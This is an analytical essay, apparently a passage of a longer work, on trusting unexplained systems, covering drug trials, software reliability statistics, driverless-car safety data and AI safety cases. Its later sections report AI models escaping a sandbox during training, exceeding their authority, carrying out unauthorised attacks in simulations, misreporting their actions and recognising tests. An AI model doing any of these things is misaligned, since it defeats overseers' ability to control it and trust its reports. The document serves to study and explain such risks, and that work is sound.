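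A randomised trial provides a fair comparison in place of an explanation. Researchers assign the drug at random, so the two groups should be alike in other respects, including those nobody has thought of. But trials often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and most are too short or too small to reveal slow or rare harms. After a drug is approved, doctors report suspected side effects, and researchers search medical records for others. Doctors' reports work best for unusual harms, because a doctor who sees a common illness has little reason to suspect a drug.

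The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused a kind of harm that is also common without the drug. The FDA approved it in 1999 after trials in which about 5,000 people took it. Merck withdrew it in 2004, when a longer trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on a placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have seen one extra case about every three years, among others that would have happened anyway.

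Researchers could explain how rofecoxib worked better than they could explain aspirin in 1899. Chemists had designed it to block only one of the two enzymes that aspirin blocks, to spare the stomach. In 1999 Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues found that a similar drug reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots, but not of a substance that promotes them. This gave them reason to suspect a danger to the heart. In a large trial in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those on another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck, which made rofecoxib, argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. The explanation had correctly predicted the harm, but only a placebo-controlled trial settled the dispute.

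### What a run without failures shows

If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, a million users might include 1,000 injured people.

The calculation assumes that every trial has the same probability p of failure and that the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the chance of another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible failure rate, we set this equal to 5%:

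(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%. The value 3/n is called the 95% upper bound.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or a thousand machines about 340 years.

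Aviation has a requirement of this size. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time. If it had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 3 per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the limit. The aircraft would be retired before their record could show that they had met the requirement.

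Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that engineers testing 10,000 copies of the software at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, but Littlewood and Strigini show why this takes so long. In one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures grew 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, but this took an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later repairs help less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once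 in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out.

Redundancy is another possible shortcut. Butler and Finelli consider three programs, written by separate teams, whose outputs go to a vote. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Separate teams sometimes make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

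Prior knowledge can make a large difference to what a test shows. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if someone knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Judging by the test alone, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 0.1% chance of running another million. Now suppose that an engineer has good grounds, before any testing, to be 90% sure that the program contains no dangerous fault. A test without failures can only strengthen that belief, so the chance of another million hours without failure is at least 90%. Understanding why a certain failure cannot happen therefore provides assurance that no practical test could. But the 90% figure itself needs evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini thought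 that a development method's success on a few earlier projects could not justify so much confidence.

### What aviation does instead

The authorities who certify airliners judge software mainly by how its makers developed and checked it. Littlewood and Strigini quote the standard these authorities used, which set no numerical limit for software errors on the grounds that no available method of estimating their probability was reliable enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes nearly the same statement from a later version. Developers instead have to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, review it and test it, with stricter checks where failure could have worse consequences.

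Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low probability of failure and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Good practice makes faults less likely, but nobody could say by how much. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they concluded that their main point still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulator was accurate and whether it recognised wrong answers. Littlewood and Strigini were also disappointed that nobody had systematically recorded how often properties engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

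Engineers can also design aircraft so that they are easier to analyse. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, small changes to systems that have already proved reliable, and separate safety systems. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advise using few interacting parts. Each of these makes it easier to understand what could go wrong, and engineers can use that understanding to assess some of the risks that testing cannot.

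Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed. By the 3/n rule, testers could confirm a rate of one in 10,000 with about 30,000 successful trials. Other safety systems that worked differently had to provide the rest of the protection.

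### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the largest current test of whether people can rely on a machine because of its record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software includes large neural networks, so its engineers cannot fully explain every decision the cars make.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. It uses police records to compare their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to Carrier Management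 (2026), they counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the crash rates.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
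| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The difference in injuries is too large to be chance. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The 95% upper bound for three observed crashes is below eight, about 87% less than the human figure if that figure is right.

The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish. People do not report all their crashes, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of those with injuries. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The IIHS study avoids the correction but relies on the researchers' judgment and had to use Waymo's own mileage. It found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes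 that Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

Empty cars also affect the comparison because they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. However, this cannot explain why crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so automatic emergency braking might account for much of the advantage. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The data are good evidence that Waymo's cars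 injure fewer people than the present mix of drivers on the same city streets, but not that the cars drive better than a careful person in a new car.

Deaths are much rarer, so it takes far longer to measure their rate. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to travel to match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the answer is

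3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Waymo has driven almost that far, but not without a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human figure also includes deaths that a driver could not have prevented. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because statisticians would need to observe nearly a hundred deaths.

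The 1.09 is only a rough standard for Waymo, because it covers all American roads, including motorways. It also divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts once, even though both cars were in a fatal crash. A fair figure for fatal crashes involving a Waymo car would therefore be higher than 1.09, and the distance needed would be shorter. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries because the company has not driven far enough to separate them, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

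### When the assumptions fail

These calculations apply only if future use resembles the tests. Waymo's comparison covers city streets with little snow, so it provides little evidence about motorways or Minnesota winters. Waymo has also changed its software many times, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. An explanation can help people judge which differences matter. If engineers know that snow hides lane markings and scatters the light from a car's sensors, they can expect problems in Minnesota before they have any crash data from there.

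Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused the flight software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond when the nose went down. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure itself, which also set off several other alarms and made the situation much more confusing for the real pilots. Boeing's engineers had access to all the code, so being able to understand a system does not guarantee that anyone will ask the right question about it. Understanding the fault did allow Boeing to fix it without waiting for more crashes to show which change would work. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could push the nose down.

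The trials must also be independent, but thousands of cars that run the same software can meet the same problem at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. If the crossings had been independent, 7,000 successes would have been reassuring under the 3/n rule. Tests of one car at a time could not have revealed the problem, but someone who knew that all the cars depended on the same staff could have predicted it.

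Finally, the system must behave the same way in tests as it does in normal use. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and switched on the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered it by measuring emissions on the road, and engineers who later examined the code could identify the conditions that switched the controls on and off.

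Language models might cause a similar problem without anyone intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked several models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 out of 1, where guessing would score 0.5. It could recognise many of the tests, though this does not show that it behaved differently in them. If it did, running more tests would not help. Testers could make their tests more realistic, as the researchers in West Virginia did, but they could not be sure that they had removed every clue. To rule the problem out, they would need to know what determines the model's behaviour. Researchers cannot yet work this out from a neural network's weights the way engineers worked it out from Volkswagen's code.

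## What to require before relying on an unexplained system

Tests can miss a danger that an explanation would reveal, but patients may die while researchers look for the explanation. Philosophers and computer scientists therefore disagree about what to require before relying on a system nobody can explain. Some would accept a good track record, while others want a model that people can read, or at least a commitment to explain it later.

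### Whether a good record is enough

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge medical AI by how accurately it does a particular task, whether or not anyone can explain its answers. He pointed out that doctors have always used some treatments they could not explain, and that their explanations have often been wrong.

Two heart drugs of the 1980s are evidence for his view. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the irregular beats. In a trial published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

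Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) defend a similar view, which they call computational reliabilism, about computer simulations too long for anyone to follow step by step. They argue that scientists may trust a simulation if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. The evidence for this can include tests of the program against known solutions and measurements, checks that small changes in the assumptions do not greatly change the results, the track record of similar programs, and the judgment of experts.

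A system's past success is stronger evidence about new cases when people understand why it works. Engineers who simulate a bridge know the equations for steel, so they have good reason to trust the program for a slightly longer bridge. A neural network trained on medical records isn't based on equations like these, so its success with past patients is weaker evidence about different ones.

A program can also have an excellent record and still be dangerous. In the 1990s researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe how one program learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the program to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care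 that was saving them. More tests on old records would only have confirmed the rule. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read this program's rules, and they then decided against a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same rule.

Reading the rule exposed the danger without putting any patients at risk. London can answer that he wants evidence for each specific use, and that a trial in which the program chose who went home would also have exposed the danger. But patients might have died in that trial.

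### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to read. She objected to the common practice of training an opaque model and then a simpler one to explain it. If the simple model agrees with the opaque one in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and if it always agreed, nobody would need the opaque one. She proposed that, for certain decisions, nobody should use an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well.

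Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules that predicted rearrest within two years about as accurately, using only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used only age and earlier convictions and predicted correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

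Rudin's proposal works well for data of this kind, where each column already means something to people. It helps less with language or protein structures, because nobody has a readable model that performs as well as the best neural networks.

Readable models do not always help people catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But they were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too many numbers to look at.

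Some invented figures show what London and Rudin disagree about when the opaque model is more accurate. Suppose the opaque model makes mistakes with 5% of patients and a readable model with 6%, so the opaque model makes 100 fewer mistakes per 10,000 patients. Then the hospital changes how it treats people. The opaque model's error rate rises to 20%, but the readable model's rises only to 10%, because staff can see what has gone wrong and correct for it. The opaque model now makes 1,000 more mistakes per 10,000 patients. It is still the better choice overall if fewer than about 9% of patients arrive after such a change. The choice therefore depends on how often conditions change and whether staff actually notice the readable model's errors.

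People can also understand how a model works without understanding its subject. Anyone can see how Rudin's three rules produce a prediction, but the rules do not explain why people commit crimes or how to prevent crime.

### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) accepts that individual unexplained answers can be useful, but he is more concerned about what happens as they accumulate. He calls the gap between the answers people use and the explanations they have "intellectual debt". He expects it to cause the most trouble when unexplained systems interact.

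Drugs are one of his examples. With 1,500 drugs there are about 1.1 million possible pairs and 561 million possible groups of three, so nobody can test every combination. An explanation can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Around 1990, doctors found that the hay fever drug terfenadine could dangerously disturb the heartbeat of people who also took the antifungal drug ketoconazole. Ketoconazole blocks the liver enzyme that breaks terfenadine down. Companies now test new drugs against the main liver enzymes. If there are ten such enzymes, 1,500 drugs need 15,000 tests instead of more than a million, although these tests miss interactions that don't involve those enzymes.

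Zittrain also describes two booksellers on Amazon whose programs set prices in response to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules in 2011. One program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

which doubles it about every three rounds. A book about flies reached more than 23 million dollars before anyone stepped in.

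The booksellers' case also weakens Zittrain's argument, because both programs were simple. Each owner could have explained their own program but didn't know about the other's. Explaining every system separately would therefore not remove the danger he describes, because someone also has to know which systems are connected. Zittrain suggested a kind of balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained answers, which would help with both problems.

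### Using results before anyone understands them

Heidari and Mohseni propose something close to this balance sheet for science. Under their proposal, researchers who report a result found by AI should state whether any human can explain why it holds, and anyone whose argument relies on an unexplained result should say so. Funders should pay people to work out the missing explanations, starting with those for results that many others depend on or whose failure would do serious or hard-to-reverse damage.

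People may use a verified result in the meantime. For example, a drug that has passed its trials needs no exception. The framework has a stricter, two-part test for handing research tasks to AI. First, scientists should delegate a task only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. By this test, AI can do most of the checking of whether results reproduce, but researchers should make the final judgment about what those results mean.

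Heidari and Mohseni prefer to test whether researchers can answer for their work without a machine, in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, because nobody can see whether a researcher thought about a problem before asking one. They follow this approach in their own paper, and disclose that the AI model Claude drafted several passages from points they supplied, including the section that proposes these rules, and that they then edited the drafts.

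In an emergency, researchers may hand even the investigation and its interpretation to AI, on four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose what they have done, and explaining the results must become a priority afterwards. People must still choose the goals. A democratic decision might take longer than the emergency allows, but a legislature could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance what counts as an emergency.

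The philosopher Ortmann (2025) argues that none of this is necessary, because people can rely on AI once they have established that it is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding is itself an aim of science, but that will not persuade someone who only wants a cure. They also make a stronger, practical argument that a previously reliable program may fail on new problems, and that people who understand the subject can check it independently.

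The proposed label is also too simple for results that people only partly understand, such as aspirin in 1899. The label would be more useful if it named what people don't yet understand instead of answering yes or no.

### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to design them so that the organisations using them can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Makers must also state how accurate the system is and when it is likely to fail. The people who oversee it must be able to recognise its limits, override its answers and stop it. The Act does not require anyone to explain how a neural network works. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them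 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Human oversight may provide less protection than the Act assumes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggested rating was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The Act's warning to overseers against trusting a machine too much may therefore not be enough.

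The American drug regulator, the FDA, takes a different approach in draft guidance from January 2025. The guidance covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not those that companies use to discover drugs. A company first defines the question the model will help to answer and the model's exact role. It then judges the risk from how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. For example, a model that alone decides which patients need monitoring in hospital for a life-threatening reaction needs much stronger evidence than one that checks how full vials are when the factory also measures them another way. If the evidence is too weak, the company can test more, change the model or give it less influence. Giving the model less influence is useful for opaque systems because it makes them safer without explaining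 them.

AI companies have begun to borrow safety cases from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most capable AI models. Developers of these models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough, but they can do so without explaining how it works, for example by showing that it cannot reach anything it could damage.

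OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In such training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard. Under the guidelines, developers should keep models from escaping, monitor what they do and avoid rewarding them for cheating. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

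An incident a week earlier shows how such an argument could help. A model in training that was supposed to have no internet access got through a gap and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. A safety case would have had to include the claim that staff could stop a run before it did harm, and a reviewer could have asked for a drill to test that claim. The guidelines now call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

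A safety case can also be completed without establishing that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, soon after its makers had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the makers had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Most of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, has a similar concern about OpenAI's guidelines, which he thinks rely too much on listing risks people have already thought of.

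OpenAI has since put more of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Another, Goodfire, will study the models' internal workings. The assessors have less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive,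 Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Before crossing the first limit, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories cannot easily compare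 their perplexity figures and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand or can supervise a model.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It sometimes went ahead without asking permission, or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. The chatbot incident involved a different model.

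GPT-6.1 Astra was capable enough to release, and it gave up less easily on difficult tasks than earlier models, but OpenAI lacked assurance about its behaviour. The company may also have had commercial reasons for withholding it, since Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business and thought users would not have liked the model.

Better understanding would probably not have changed OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. The tests found faults that made it unfit for customers, and OpenAI could see that without knowing their cause. Even if engineers had fully explained why the model exceeded its authority, they would still have had to fix it before release.

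Understanding could have made more of a difference earlier. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. Training that rewards persistence may teach a model to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. At present, engineers have to train the model to find out how far a given change in the rewards will push it in each direction. If they could predict this, they might avoid the fault instead of finding it afterwards.

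They also need to know whether a repair will hold outside the tests. Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show why this is difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. But The Next Web reports that in simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The tests rank the models in opposite orders, and without knowing what determines the behaviour, nobody can say which test better predicts how the models will behave at a company.

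The same developer builds both models and decides when to release them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI was right to scrap the model but should not have been the one to decide, because it loses money by delaying a release. He wants governments to assess new models.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was about seven weeks after the decision. In that time, a developer can get a model through its tests by training it differently, whether or not it finds out why the old one failed.

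There may also be a limit to what anyone can explain. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models may use distinctions for which people have no concept. It argues formally that an idealised model has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties cannot be described. No one knows whether trained models use any of these, as the paper acknowledges. It adds that researchers could still locate such a distinction, change it and measure the effect. That would let engineers predict some of what a model does, even if they could not explain why.

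### A graded set of requirements

The following scale combines these positions and rules and is not an existing standard. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a partial precedent. It prioritizes risks that are severe and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and it requires stronger safeguards as a model's capabilities increase.

| Criterion | Basic requirement | Further requirement when the risk is greater |
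|---|---|---|
| Severity of failure | Tests showing that failures are rare enough for the people affected to accept | Where tests cannot confirm this, an explanation of why the failure will not happen, or a separate system that limits the damage |
| Reversibility | A way to stop using the system and repair the harm | Gradual introduction, and human approval of every irreversible step |
| Distance from tested conditions | Tests that resemble the intended use | New tests after every important change, or an explanation of why the old results still apply |
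| Independence of the checks | Evidence that does not come only from the system itself | Examination by outsiders who gain nothing from approval and can publish what they find |
| Ability to carry on without the system | A known alternative | Regular practice in using the alternative |

Severity and reversibility determine how much assurance people need, while distance and independence determine how far they can trust the evidence. A good result on one criterion does not make up for a bad one on another, since a million successful tests in the wrong conditions may provide very little evidence. The third criterion would have helped the Royal Navy by requiring it to test limes before replacing lemons with them. People should also compare the risk of using the system with what happens if they don't use it. A dying patient with no other treatment can reasonably accept a drug that a healthy person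 should refuse.

The three examples below are a new painkiller with an unknown mechanism, a machine-made proof that nobody has read, and an AI agent with access to a company's computers and the internet.

| | Painkiller | Proof | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Deaths are possible, and millions may take it | Low, unless a safety system relies on it | Lost data or money, or attacks on other organisations |
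| Reversibility | Patients can stop taking it, but some injuries are permanent | Mathematicians can withdraw it and anything based on it | The company can stop the agent but cannot recall data it has sent |
| Distance | Small for people like those in the trials, large for pregnant women | None, if the formal statement says what people think it says | Large, and the agent may recognise tests |
| Independence | Good, if a regulator examines the trial data | Good, if separately written programs check it | Poor, if the developer both designs the tests and approves the release |
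| Carrying on without it | Easy, because there are other painkillers | Easy, because authors can state the result as an assumption | Harder as staff lose practice |

The existing rules for unexplained drugs are mostly enough for the painkiller, as long as someone looks for rare harms after approval. Pregnant women should normally avoid the drug until there is separate evidence that it is safe in pregnancy, because harm to a fetus may be permanent.

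Mathematicians can use the proof without an explanation once several programs have checked it and experts have read the formal statement. Papers that depend on it should say so.

The agent should face the most requirements, but how many depends on what the company lets it do. If it only writes code on an isolated computer, it needs little beyond ordinary testing, because a person can review or delete its work. If it can also pay bills, delete records and contact other organisations, the company should first have outsiders test it in realistic conditions, keep logs that the agent cannot alter and make sure that staff can still do the work. Even then, the conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that tests alone cannot yet justify letting such an agent take irreversible steps by itself. The company can instead have it prepare payments for a person to approve. The radiologists' mistakes suggest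 that this person should check each payment against the original invoice, not the agent's summary.
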